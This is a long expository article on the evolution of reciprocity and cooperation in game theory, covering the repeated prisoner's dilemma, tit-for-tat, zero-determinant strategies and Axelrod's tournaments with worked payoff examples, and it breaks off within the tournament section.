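# The evolution of reciprocity and other-regarding preferences, and when cooperators out-earn the self-interested

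## The repeated dilemma and three meanings of earning more

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when each individual's gain depends on what the others do. One of its central problems is explaining why individuals help each other. A helper gives something up and someone else benefits, so an individual who takes help and gives none would seem certain to do better than those who help. Shared genes explain help between close relatives, but animals also help non-relatives, and people help strangers.

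The literature offers two kinds of answer. One is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have helped them (direct reciprocity) or those known to have helped others (indirect reciprocity). The other is other-regarding preferences, which lead individuals to give weight to others' payoffs as well as their own. In either case, helpers have to leave at least as many offspring, or attract at least as many imitators, as individuals who pursue only their own gain.

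The modern form of the question goes back to Trivers's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), which presented a model in which selection can work against cheaters, individuals who take help and do not return it. Trivers applied the model to cleaning symbioses, warning cries in birds and humans. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, recast the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma among strategies that compete in a population. Most later work has used the same approach.

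### One round

The prisoner's dilemma is older than its use in biology. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to play several rounds of different two-player games. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, players who each did the best for themselves ended up with a result that was bad for both. Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. When one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Defecting then earns more against both a cooperator (T > R) and a defector (P > S), although both players do better when they both cooperate than when they both defect (R > P).

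The simplest version is the donation game, in which cooperating means paying a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the numbers for everything that follows, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Suppose each pair plays once in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the average payoffs. If i of the N individuals are cooperators, a cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). A cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet because nobody meets themselves. The defector therefore earns c + b/(N − 1) more than the cooperator, whether cooperators are rare or common. With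 b = 3 and c = 1, in a population of 100 with 50 cooperators, a cooperator averages 0.48 and a defector 1.52. With 90 cooperators, the averages are 1.70 and 2.73. As the population grows, the defector's lead approaches c.

To get from payoffs to evolution one needs a rule for how types spread. The payoffs that matter are material payoffs, what a player actually gains in offspring, money or imitators. The standard rule for a large population is the replicator dynamics:

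dx/dt = x(π − π̄)

Here x is a type's share of the population, π is that type's average payoff, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A type's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. This growth may be biological or cultural. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), for instance, a strategy can spread either because successful individuals reproduce or because others copy them. In the one-shot donation game, cooperators earn less than the average in every mix of cooperators and defectors, so their share falls until none are left.

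### Many rounds

Flood and Dresher's colleagues seemed to grow more cooperative over time. John Nash's notion of equilibrium predicts defection in a single round, but he argued that the experimenters had given the players a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That is a different game, because a player can respond to what the partner did before.

The usual model adds a continuation probability, δ. After each round, the same two players play another with probability δ and otherwise never play each other again. (The same mathematics describes a game that never ends in which players give each round's payoff δ times the weight of the previous round's.) The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9.

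A strategy in this game specifies what a player does in the first round and after every possible history. Two of the many possible strategies are enough to show the logic. A player who follows "always defect" never helps. A player who follows tit-for-tat, the strategy that Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and expect 2 × 10 = 20 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector gains 3 in the first round and the other player loses 1. From the second round on, both defect and get nothing. Two defectors get nothing in any round.

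| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − δ) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| **Always defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

Suppose nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat. A rare defector then earns b per pairing while the residents earn (b − c)/(1 − δ). The residents do better if b − c > b(1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ > c/b.

Nowak's general rule for direct reciprocity is that the chance of another encounter must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. In the example, that chance is 0.9, well above the ratio of 1/3.

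Against a tit-for-tat partner, each act of help costs c now and brings back b in the next round, if there is one. Each act is therefore worth δb − c on average, or 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, regardless of what else has happened in the game. The partner's opening cooperation adds 3 whatever the player does. Over an expected 10 rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 3 + 10 × 1.7 = 20, while one who never cooperates earns 3. Helping has a positive return when δ exceeds c/b, so no strategy, including one that mixes cooperation and defection, then earns more against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation. When δ is below c/b, the return is negative and the best reply is to defect in every round.

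Let x be the share of tit-for-tat players in a large well-mixed population, with defectors making up the rest. A tit-for-tat player earns 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1 on average, and a defector earns 3x. Tit-for-tat players therefore earn more when 18x > 1, or when their share exceeds 1/18, about 5.6%. Under the replicator dynamics, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(18x − 1), so a population that starts below 1/18 converges to universal defection and one that starts above it converges to universal tit-for-tat.

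For other values, the threshold is c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)]. It is one half when δ = 0.5 and about 1 in 200 when δ = 0.99. As δ falls towards c/b, the threshold rises to 1, so when δ is just above c/b, tit-for-tat earns more than defection only if almost everybody already plays it.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, it earns more than any rare newcomer. Always-defect passes that test against tit-for-tat (0 against −1), and tit-for-tat passes it against always-defect (20 against 3), which is why the starting mix decides the outcome. Tit-for-tat is not fully stable, however, once players who cooperate unconditionally can also appear. They earn 20 among tit-for-tat players, exactly what tit-for-tat players earn, so selection does not work against them. Hilbe and colleagues describe how unconditional cooperators can become common by chance and defectors can then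 spread. In the example, a defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator.

### Earning more than whom?

In a pairing with a defector, the tit-for-tat player ends four points behind, −1 against 3. The gap equals b + c and does not depend on how long the game lasts, because all of it arises in the first round. Against another tit-for-tat player the result is a tie. A tit-for-tat player therefore never beats a partner, and loses every single pairing with a defector. It still spreads from any share above 1/18. No paradox is involved, only two different comparisons, and the population's average payoff brings in a further one. The worked example gives all the figures:

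| Share of tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat's average | Defectors' average | Population's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.58 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1/18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 90% | 17.90 | 2.70 | 16.38 |

Selection depends on comparing the two middle columns, which show each type's average payoff over all the partners its members meet. Tit-for-tat players do well because they meet one another and earn 20 when they do, while defectors earn at most 3 from anybody. The four-point loss to a defector also counts toward the average, but it is small compared with the gains from mutual help.

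People easily slip from this comparison to the one within a pair, perhaps because so many familiar games have a winner and a loser. Axelrod (1984), in *The evolution of cooperation*, points out that the players' interests in the repeated dilemma are not strictly opposed, so both can gain, though one can also exploit the other. Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy a "rival" only if its user earns at least as much as the partner, whatever the partner does. Always-defect is a rival strategy, but in a population where everyone uses it, everyone earns 0.

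In very small populations, the two comparisons overlap. If there are only one tit-for-tat player and one defector, beating the partner also means out-earning the other type, and the defector does both. Hilbe and colleagues use this example's payoffs for a population of ten. Converted from averages per round to totals, their figures show a lone tit-for-tat player earning −1 while the nine defectors average 0.33. Two tit-for-tat players among eight defectors earn 1.33 each, while the defectors average 0.67. The lone player makes up a tenth of the population, well over 1/18, but still earns less than the defectors because it has no other tit-for-tat player to meet.

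In a well-mixed population of size N, tit-for-tat players come out ahead once there are more than (N + 20)/18 of them. That takes 2 players in a population of 10, 7 in 100, 57 in 1,000 and 55,557 in a million. The share needed falls towards 1/18 as the population grows, but the number needed grows almost in proportion to the population, so it is hard to see how a handful of reciprocators could get started in a large society where everyone meets at random.

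Part of the answer is luck, because in a finite population a rare type sometimes multiplies by chance before selection removes it. Under Nowak's rule, if a new type would out-earn the residents when it makes up one third of the population, a single mutant takes over with a probability greater than 1/N, the probability under pure chance in a population of size N. At that share tit-for-tat earns 6 and defectors earn 1, so tit-for-tat meets the condition. The rule holds for weak selection, where payoffs make only a slight difference to reproduction, and it doesn't predict how long the wait for a takeover would be. Longer games also help. Baek and colleagues let the game run for infinitely many rounds, so the loss in the first round has no effect on the average payoff. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors then earns as much as they do, and two tit-for-tat players earn more than the defectors.

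The last column of the table shows the average payoff of the whole population. A high average does not protect the cooperators who produce it. In the one-shot game, the average is (b − c)i/N, which is highest when everyone cooperates and lowest when nobody does. Since selection removes cooperators at every mix, it steadily lowers the average. Nowak notes that this does not contradict Fisher's fundamental theorem, according to which selection raises average fitness, because the theorem assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on who else is in the population. Cooperators in the population with 90 of them earn 1.70 each, far more than the 0.30 a defector gets in a population of 100 with only 10 cooperators. They still lose ground because they are competing with the defectors in their own population, who earn 2.73. Comparing whole populations tells us which would be better to live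 in, but it predicts what spreads only if populations themselves compete or individuals can move between them.

The highest average does not always come from full cooperation either. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, scores simulated populations by their average payoff, scaled between the lowest and the highest that the repeated game allows. In the donation game, this score equals the rate of cooperation. But in prisoner's dilemmas where T + S exceeds 2R, two players earn the highest average by taking turns exploiting each other. If T rises from 3 to 6 in the table of single-round payoffs, each player in an alternating pair averages 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for steady cooperation.

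A similar complication arises in one-shot games. *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010) examines cases in which defection dominates but a group earns the most when only some of its members cooperate, at those members' expense. With T = 6, a large group's average payoff is highest, at about 2.08, when five sixths cooperate, but the cooperators get 1.5 and the defectors 5. This doesn't happen in the donation game, because T + S = b − c is always less than 2R.

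### Strategies and motives

Tit-for-tat is a rule for acting that doesn't include a reason to follow it. A preference is a motive, a ranking of outcomes that the player uses to choose actions after assessing the situation. Models of other-regarding preferences commonly assume that a player maximises their own payoff plus α times their partner's, with α = 0 for someone wholly selfish.

A wholly selfish player facing a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 by defecting throughout and 20 by cooperating throughout. Each act of help brings a net return of 1.7, so the selfish player helps in every round. Tit-for-tat is itself one of the best replies to this partner. Two people can therefore reciprocate for years without caring about each other, and an observer who saw only their moves could not tell them from friends. If the game were certain to end after the current round, the same selfish player would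 defect.

Cooperating in a single round changes an altruist's own payoff by −c and the partner's by +b, so an altruist who puts weight α on the partner's payoff cooperates when αb > c, which here means α above 1/3. This threshold for concern is c/b, the same as the threshold for the chance of meeting again. An altruist with α = 1/2 values each act of help at −1 + 3/2 = +1/2, so even when the partner always defects, the altruist helps in every round instead of retaliating. After the expected ten rounds, the altruist has −10 and the defector has 30. A tit-for-tat player, whatever their motive, would lose only 1 against the same partner because they would stop helping after the first round.

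The replicator dynamics depend only on material payoffs, so the altruist's satisfaction from helping does not count. The formal study of preferences starts from this difficulty, since a motive to help can persist only if the people who have it earn enough material payoff. The three comparisons apply to motives as well as to rules. In the one-shot game, two altruists with α = 1/2 earn 2 each and two selfish players earn 0 each, but when an altruist meets a selfish player, the altruist earns −1 and the selfish player earns 3.

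The word "altruism" can mislead here, because biologists usually use it to describe how an act affects the fitness of the two parties, regardless of what the actor wants. Trivers's "reciprocal altruism" primarily names a pattern of behaviour, though he also discussed the psychological system that regulates it in humans. A person might return favours out of calculation, affection for the partner, or a direct wish to repay kindness with kindness. These motives lead to different behaviour when the situation changes, for example when the partner is about to leave for good.

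## What proofs show about reciprocity between two partners

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can earn more by switching strategies while the other does not. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium when δ exceeds c/b, and two permanent defectors are in one at any δ. Infinitely many other equilibria lie between these extremes.

### The folk theorem

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two players, Alice and Bob, can average (2, 2) per round by always cooperating, (0, 0) by always defecting, and (3, −1) or (−1, 3) if one always cooperates and the other always defects. By mixing these outcomes over time, they can reach any pair of averages in between. According to the folk theorem, as Hilbe and colleagues state it, any of these pairs can arise in equilibrium if δ is large enough and both players get at least P. Neither player can get less than P in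 equilibrium, because always defecting guarantees at least that much.

The usual proof relies on a threat. The players settle on a sequence of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects forever. The sequence need not be fair. Suppose Alice is to help in every round and Bob only in every other round, starting with the first. Over a long game, she averages 0.5 per round and he averages 2.5. With δ = 0.9, Alice expects 5.8 from the start of the game if she keeps to the sequence, and 3 if she defects at once and loses Bob's help for good. At the start of a round in which Bob gives nothing, she expects 4.2 from continuing and 0 from defecting. She therefore keeps helping, and Bob expects 24.7 from the start of the game. These strategies form an equilibrium for any δ above about 0.77.

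Patience therefore makes fair cooperation possible, but it also allows lopsided bargains and mutual defection. Someone who knew only that two players were patient and self-interested could say very little about how much they would help each other. The theorem also requires that the game have no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to help in it, so neither has a reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first.

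### A way out of every equilibrium

Evolutionary stability cannot help choose among strategies in the repeated dilemma, because it requires a strategy to earn more than any rare newcomer, and none does. Two players who follow the same strategy without randomising or making mistakes pass through only one of the possible histories. A newcomer whose strategy differs only in what it prescribes for a history that never occurs therefore earns exactly as much as the original.

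Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) concluded that no pure strategy, meaning one without randomisation, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game. They thought this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how reciprocity evolves.

A new strategy that only ties with the residents is harmless on its own, but it can spread when a second new strategy is present. Suppose a few suspicious players, who defect in the first round and copy their partner from then on, keep entering a population of tit-for-tat players. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns exploiting each other, which earns the tit-for-tat player 8.9 when δ = 0.9. A "tit-for-two-tats" player, who defects only after two defections in a row, keeps cooperating after the suspicious player's first defection and earns 17. Tit-for-two-tats players also earn 20 from tit-for-tat players, the same as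 tit-for-tat players earn from one another. Tit-for-two-tats therefore spreads for as long as suspicious players keep arriving, although the suspicious players earn only 11.1 from each tit-for-tat player and stay rare.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that when the continuation probability is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant, a newcomer that earns the same as the residents, which can drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage. They call this route a stepping-stone path. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, explain how this fits with older results. The repeated dilemma has infinitely many strategies that no single rare newcomer can out-earn, but none that is safe from this kind of indirect invasion. The result also holds for finite mixtures of strategies and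 for strategies of any complexity.

The best-known path leads from tit-for-tat to defection. Here are the expected totals for the player choosing the row, with δ = 0.9:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

While there are no defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so their proportions drift by chance. If y is the share of unconditional cooperators, a lone defector earns 3(1 − y) + 30y, which exceeds the cooperators' 20 once y passes 17/27, or about 63%. In general, defectors multiply when y is above 1 − c/(δb) and fail when it is below.

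Defectors that invade may not take over. As they spread, they reduce the payoffs of unconditional cooperators far more than those of tit-for-tat players, so tit-for-tat players make up a growing share of the remaining cooperators. Solving the replicator equation for these three types gives a second threshold. Defectors take over if tit-for-tat players make up less than 1/18 of the cooperators when the invasion begins, the same fraction that tit-for-tat needs to spread among defectors. If tit-for-tat players start at a tenth of the cooperators, defectors climb to about 80% of the population and then collapse. In a small population, chance could easily eliminate the remaining cooperators at that peak.

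A population can also return from defection to cooperation, as García and van Veelen show in their 2018 paper. Suspicious players never cooperate in a population of permanent defectors, so they too can drift in. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then starts to copy loses 1.9 against a permanent defector. With a suspicious partner it earns 17, because both cooperate from the second round on. The residents all earn 0, so the newcomer out-earns them once about 10% of them are suspicious.

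### Mistakes

These paths rely on instructions for situations that never arise. If players sometimes defect by accident, every history eventually occurs, and strategies that differ only in those instructions no longer earn the same payoff. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Unconditional defection meets this condition, since nobody gains by helping a partner who will never help back.

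Tit-for-tat fails. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and the two alternate from then on. A further mistake ends the alternation, but it is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating. If they are both defecting, one more mistake starts the alternation again. When mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the pair ends up spending a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The averages in these three conditions are 2, 1 and 0, so each player gets

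¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1,

half the payoff of full cooperation.

Rarer mistakes do not change this figure, but pairs take longer to reach it. If each player slips once in a hundred moves, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and most pairs in a ten-round game never see one. In a long game, the loss is severe. Someone who cooperates unconditionally with a tit-for-tat player, however, averages close to 2, because they end a quarrel as soon as it starts. Unconditional cooperators, who spread by neutral drift in the previous path, therefore gain a real advantage.

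Players can repair the damage by forgiving some defections. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. If 1% of moves are slips, two players who forgive a tenth of defections cooperate about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for two strict tit-for-tat players.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, and the limit is easy to derive. Against a generous player, helping costs c now. It raises the chance of being helped in the next round from q to 1, so in a long game it brings back (1 − q)b. Helping pays when (1 − q)b > c, or

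q < 1 − c/b.

For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on forgiveness is 2/3. At that level, a permanent defector receives help in two thirds of rounds and averages 2 per round, the same as a cooperator. With δ = 0.9, the limit drops to 1 − c/(δb), or about 63%. This is also the share of unconditional cooperators at which defectors could invade a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, because a defector does equally well whether 63% of partners always help or every partner forgives 63% of the time.

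However, forgiveness does not meet Boyd's condition. Below the limit, helping a generous player earns more than defecting, whatever the history, even if that player has just defected by accident. The best response is therefore always to help, and a generous player who sometimes retaliates against another generous player earns less by doing so.

Win-stay, lose-shift does better in this respect. Its users repeat their last move if it earned R or T and switch if it earned P or S, so they cooperate if both players made the same move in the last round and defect otherwise. If one of two users defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues identify it as the only memory-one strategy that keeps up mutual cooperation, answers a defection with at least one round of defection, and restores cooperation between two of its users after at most one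 round.

Win-stay, lose-shift can be exploited because it returns to cooperation so soon after mutual defection. Suppose Alice uses it and Bob always defects. He gets b in the first round, when she cooperates, and nothing in the second, when she defects too. She then cooperates again and the cycle repeats, so Bob earns b every two rounds. Cooperating would earn him 2(b − c), which is better only if b > 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector averages 1.5 per round and a cooperator 2, but with b = 1.8 the defector averages 0.9 and the cooperator 0.8. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the condition becomes δ > c/(b − c), which is 1/2 when b = 3, while tit-for-tat needs only δ > 1/3.

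When the condition holds, win-stay, lose-shift passes Boyd's test. After a round in which the moves differed, Alice expects Bob to defect, so helping him would lower her payoff and delay their return to mutual cooperation. Unconditional cooperators can't drift in either. Once Alice defects by accident against one, she earns T, so she keeps defecting until another mistake interrupts her. Over a long game against an unconditional cooperator, she averages 2.5 and the cooperator averages 0.5.

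### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does.

Let Alice use a memory-one strategy in an endless game. She cooperates with probability p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only she did, p₃ after only Bob did, and p₄ after neither did. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with these four outcomes. Alice can switch from cooperation to defection only as often as she switches back, give or take one switch, so over a long game

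(1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

Moving everything to one side gives a weighted sum of the four shares that equals zero, with weights p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄. Alice controls all four weights. She picks three constants, A, B and G, and sets each weight equal to A times her own payoff in that outcome, plus B times Bob's, plus G. The sum then becomes

A × (Alice's average) + B × (Bob's average) + G = 0.

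The argument holds however Bob plays and however much he remembers. It requires only that Alice's four probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson reached the result by setting a determinant to zero, hence the name "zero-determinant strategies". The argument using switches is close to the more elementary proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012).

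The donation game illustrates the idea without the general proof. Suppose Alice looks only at Bob's last move, cooperating with probability p if he cooperated and q if he defected. If he cooperates in a share s of rounds, she cooperates in a share a = q + (p − q)s. She then averages bs − ca per round, and he averages ba − cs. Both averages are linear in s, so as Bob changes his behaviour, the pair of payoffs can only move along a straight line, which Alice sets by choosing p and q.

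To extort Bob, she sets p = 5/7 and q = 0, so she never forgives a defection and fails to return two sevenths of his help. Her average payoff is then 16s/7, twice his 8s/7. To be generous, she sets p = 1 and q = 2/7, which is generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness of 2/7. Her average payoff then falls short of 2 by twice as much as his does. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) derives a formula for generous strategies that gives the same p and q.

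| Bob cooperates in | Alice extorts: Alice, Bob | Alice plays tit-for-tat: Alice, Bob | Alice is generous: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| every round | 2.29, 1.14 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| half the rounds | 1.14, 0.57 | 1, 1 | 0.86, 1.43 |
| no round | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.29, 0.86 |

In each case, Bob raises his payoff by cooperating more. If Alice instead chooses p − q = c/b, his payoff is bq whatever he does. She can set his average payoff anywhere from 0 to 2, but Press and Dyson show that she cannot set her own.

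Their worked example of extortion uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. Alice cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after she alone cooperated, 7/26 after Bob alone did, and never after mutual defection. Her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then three times his. Bob does best by cooperating in every round, which gives him 1.91 and Alice 3.73, while full mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. As Alice raises this multiple above three, her best possible score approaches 13/3 while his falls towards 1, and in the limit he has no reason to cooperate.

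An extortioner never earns less than the partner, because the enforced relation keeps both surpluses from falling below zero and makes the extortioner's larger whenever they are positive. But "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title refers only to the comparison within the pair, and only to a partner who adapts to the extortioner's rule as though it could not change. In repeated numerical trials, a partner who kept making small changes that raised his own score always ended up cooperating fully, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must always happen. A partner who believes the extortioner might relent can refuse to cooperate, which leaves both with no surplus until one of them gives way. Some people resist extortion in experiments.

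Two extortioners who use this rule against each other both average zero, because each player's average would have to be twice the other's. Even if they began by cooperating, each would return only five sevenths of the other's help, and cooperation would die away. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) generalizes this by describing each zero-determinant strategy with two numbers, the slope of the line it enforces and the baseline payoff a user earns from another user of the same strategy. The baseline is P for an extortioner and R for a generous player.

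The averages for meetings between the extortioner and the generous player of the example are these:

| | Partner is generous | Partner extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Extortioner** | 1.33 | 0 |

When a generous player meets an extortioner, the generous player earns half as much (0.67 against 1.33). But whichever type the partner is, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would with that same partner. With a generous partner, the generous player earns 2 and an extortioner would earn 1.33. With an extortionate partner, the payoffs are 0.67 and 0. In a large well-mixed population, generous players therefore out-earn extortioners at every mix of the two.

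A player has less of this control when the game may end. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the extortioner of the example must open with defection and cooperate with probability 5/(7δ) after her partner cooperates, which is possible only if δ is at least 5/7. Tit-for-tat equalises payoffs only in an endless game, because it would otherwise need a probability of 1/δ, which is more than 1. For the general case, Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give the exact condition under which a player can enforce a relation and the smallest δ required. They also prove that a longer memory does not let a player enforce more relations. She can enforce any enforceable relation using only her partner's last move and the probability with which she herself last cooperated.

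*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) drops an assumption that earlier proofs made about the endless game, that the share of rounds ending in each of the four outcomes settles down over time. A partner can prevent this by cooperating for ever longer stretches and then defecting for even longer ones. Ueda shows that the expected total deviation from the enforced relation stays within a fixed bound after any number of rounds. For tit-for-tat in the donation game, the gap between the two players' totals is at most b + c, or 4, which is the lead a permanent defector takes over tit-for-tat in the first round.

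### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

The same identity about switches helps sort strategies by what they guarantee. Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy a partner strategy if it meets two conditions. First, two players who use it both average R. Second, anyone who plays differently against it averages at most R, and averages R only if the user does too. The mathematician Ethan Akin had earlier called these "good strategies". Two users are in equilibrium, since neither can get more than R by playing differently. A rival strategy guarantees only that its user never averages less than the opponent.

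Tit-for-tat is a partner strategy. Generous tit-for-tat is also one if its generosity stays below the limit, and win-stay, lose-shift is one when b > 2c. Extortion and always-defect are rival strategies. Always-cooperate and tit-for-two-tats are neither. Always-cooperate gives a defector 3 per round. Tit-for-two-tats is less exploitable, but an opponent who defects every other round still averages 2.5 without provoking retaliation.

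No strategy, however long its memory, can be both a partner and a rival in a game with a finite expected length. A partner strategy must cooperate in the first round, because otherwise two users could not get R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, in every round. A rival strategy must defect in the first round, because otherwise a permanent defector would gain a lead that the user could never make up. In an endless game without mistakes, the first round does not affect the average payoff, and tit-for-tat is both.

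When players can make mistakes, that exception no longer applies to memory-one players. A rival must never cooperate after mutual defection (p₄ = 0), or a permanent defector would profit from it. It must also have p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. The identity then gives p₃v₃ ≥ (1 − p₂)v₂ ≥ p₃v₂, so Alice exploits Bob at least as often as he exploits her, leaving aside the degenerate case in which she repeats her opening move forever.

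When two such rivals are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other cooperates in the next round with probability p₂ and the one who erred cooperates with probability p₃. They return to mutual cooperation with probability p₂p₃ and fall into mutual defection with probability (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). Since p₂ + p₃ is at most 1, mutual defection is at least as likely as recovery. Only another mistake gets them out of mutual defection, and the same probabilities then apply. When mistakes are rare, two memory-one rivals therefore average at most half of b − c, the same level that tit-for-tat falls to.

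The obstacle is that a single remembered round does not separate punishment from provocation. After Bob has punished Alice's slip, all she knows is that she cooperated and he defected. She would know exactly the same if he had started the quarrel. A player with a longer memory can tell these cases apart. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, build on a two-player strategy that looks back three rounds and follows five rules:

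- cooperate after mutual cooperation;
- accept punishment for one's own mistake;
- punish a partner's defection;
- take a chance to recover cooperation when one arises;
- defect in all other circumstances.

If Alice defects by mistake, Bob defects once while she cooperates, and then both cooperate. Over those two rounds she receives 3 and −1 and he receives −1 and 3, so both end up with the same total, 2 less than uninterrupted cooperation would have given them. A persistent defector can exploit a player using this strategy only briefly, and over an endless game the early gain vanishes from the average. Murase and Baek call such a strategy a friendly rival. Two users cooperate almost all the time when mistakes are rare, and no opponent averages more than a user does. Their version for a group of n players uses the previous 2n − 1 rounds. Their later paper, *Grouping promotes both partnership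 and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023), confirms that no memory-one strategy is a friendly rival.

This is consistent with Dimou and McAvoy's theorem that longer memory does not expand the payoff relations one player can impose on any opponent. A friendly rival must also restore cooperation with another friendly rival after a defection, which requires the players to remember who defected first.

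### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Proving that a path exists does not establish how often a population will take it. In a population of 100 playing tit-for-tat, with δ = 0.9 and no mistakes, defectors gain an advantage once about 63 players have drifted to unconditional cooperation. By chance alone, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have a 1 in 63 probability of reaching that number before dying out. In a population of a million, the probability is about 1 in 630,000. The return from universal defection looks easier because suspicious players need to reach only a tenth of the population. The probability of that is about 1 in 10 in a population of 100 and 1 in 100,000 in a population of a million.

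These results do not establish that cooperation lasts longer than defection. The way back takes two particular newcomers in the right order, and the odds above leave out how often each appears. García and van Veelen (2018) argue that how players come by new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated those strategies are. Counting the strategies of each kind does not help either, because, as Hilbe and colleagues point out, a strategy drawn at random from those that react only to the partner's last move has zero probability of being exactly a partner or a rival strategy. To estimate how long a population stays near each equilibrium, one has to specify its size, the strength of selection and the supply of newcomers, and then usually simulate the process on a computer.

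## What tournaments and simulated populations show about reciprocity

Computer tournaments, which came first, show which strategy scores highest against a fixed set of strategies. In the simulated populations that followed, the mix of strategies changes because players copy successful ones and abandon others.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) invited people who had written on game theory to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and received 14. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated earned 600 points each and two that always defected earned 200. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score over all 15 pairings, with no bonus for outscoring a partner. Tit-for-tat,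 submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504.

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-examined the full table of scores. Tit-for-tat outscored none of its partners, as its rule guarantees. The program that outscored the most partners (twelve) averaged only 328 points and finished eleventh. Across the whole field, a program's points did not correlate significantly with the number of partners it outscored.

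The eight leading programs were all "nice", in Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect, though the scores imply that two of them defected in the last two rounds. They earned between 594 and 602 from one another, so their order depended on what they earned from the other seven. Two of those seven, by Graaskamp and Downing, made most of the difference, and Axelrod called them kingmakers. The last column below leaves both out of the average:

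| Program | Average, all 15 pairings | From Graaskamp | From Downing | Average without these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 511 |
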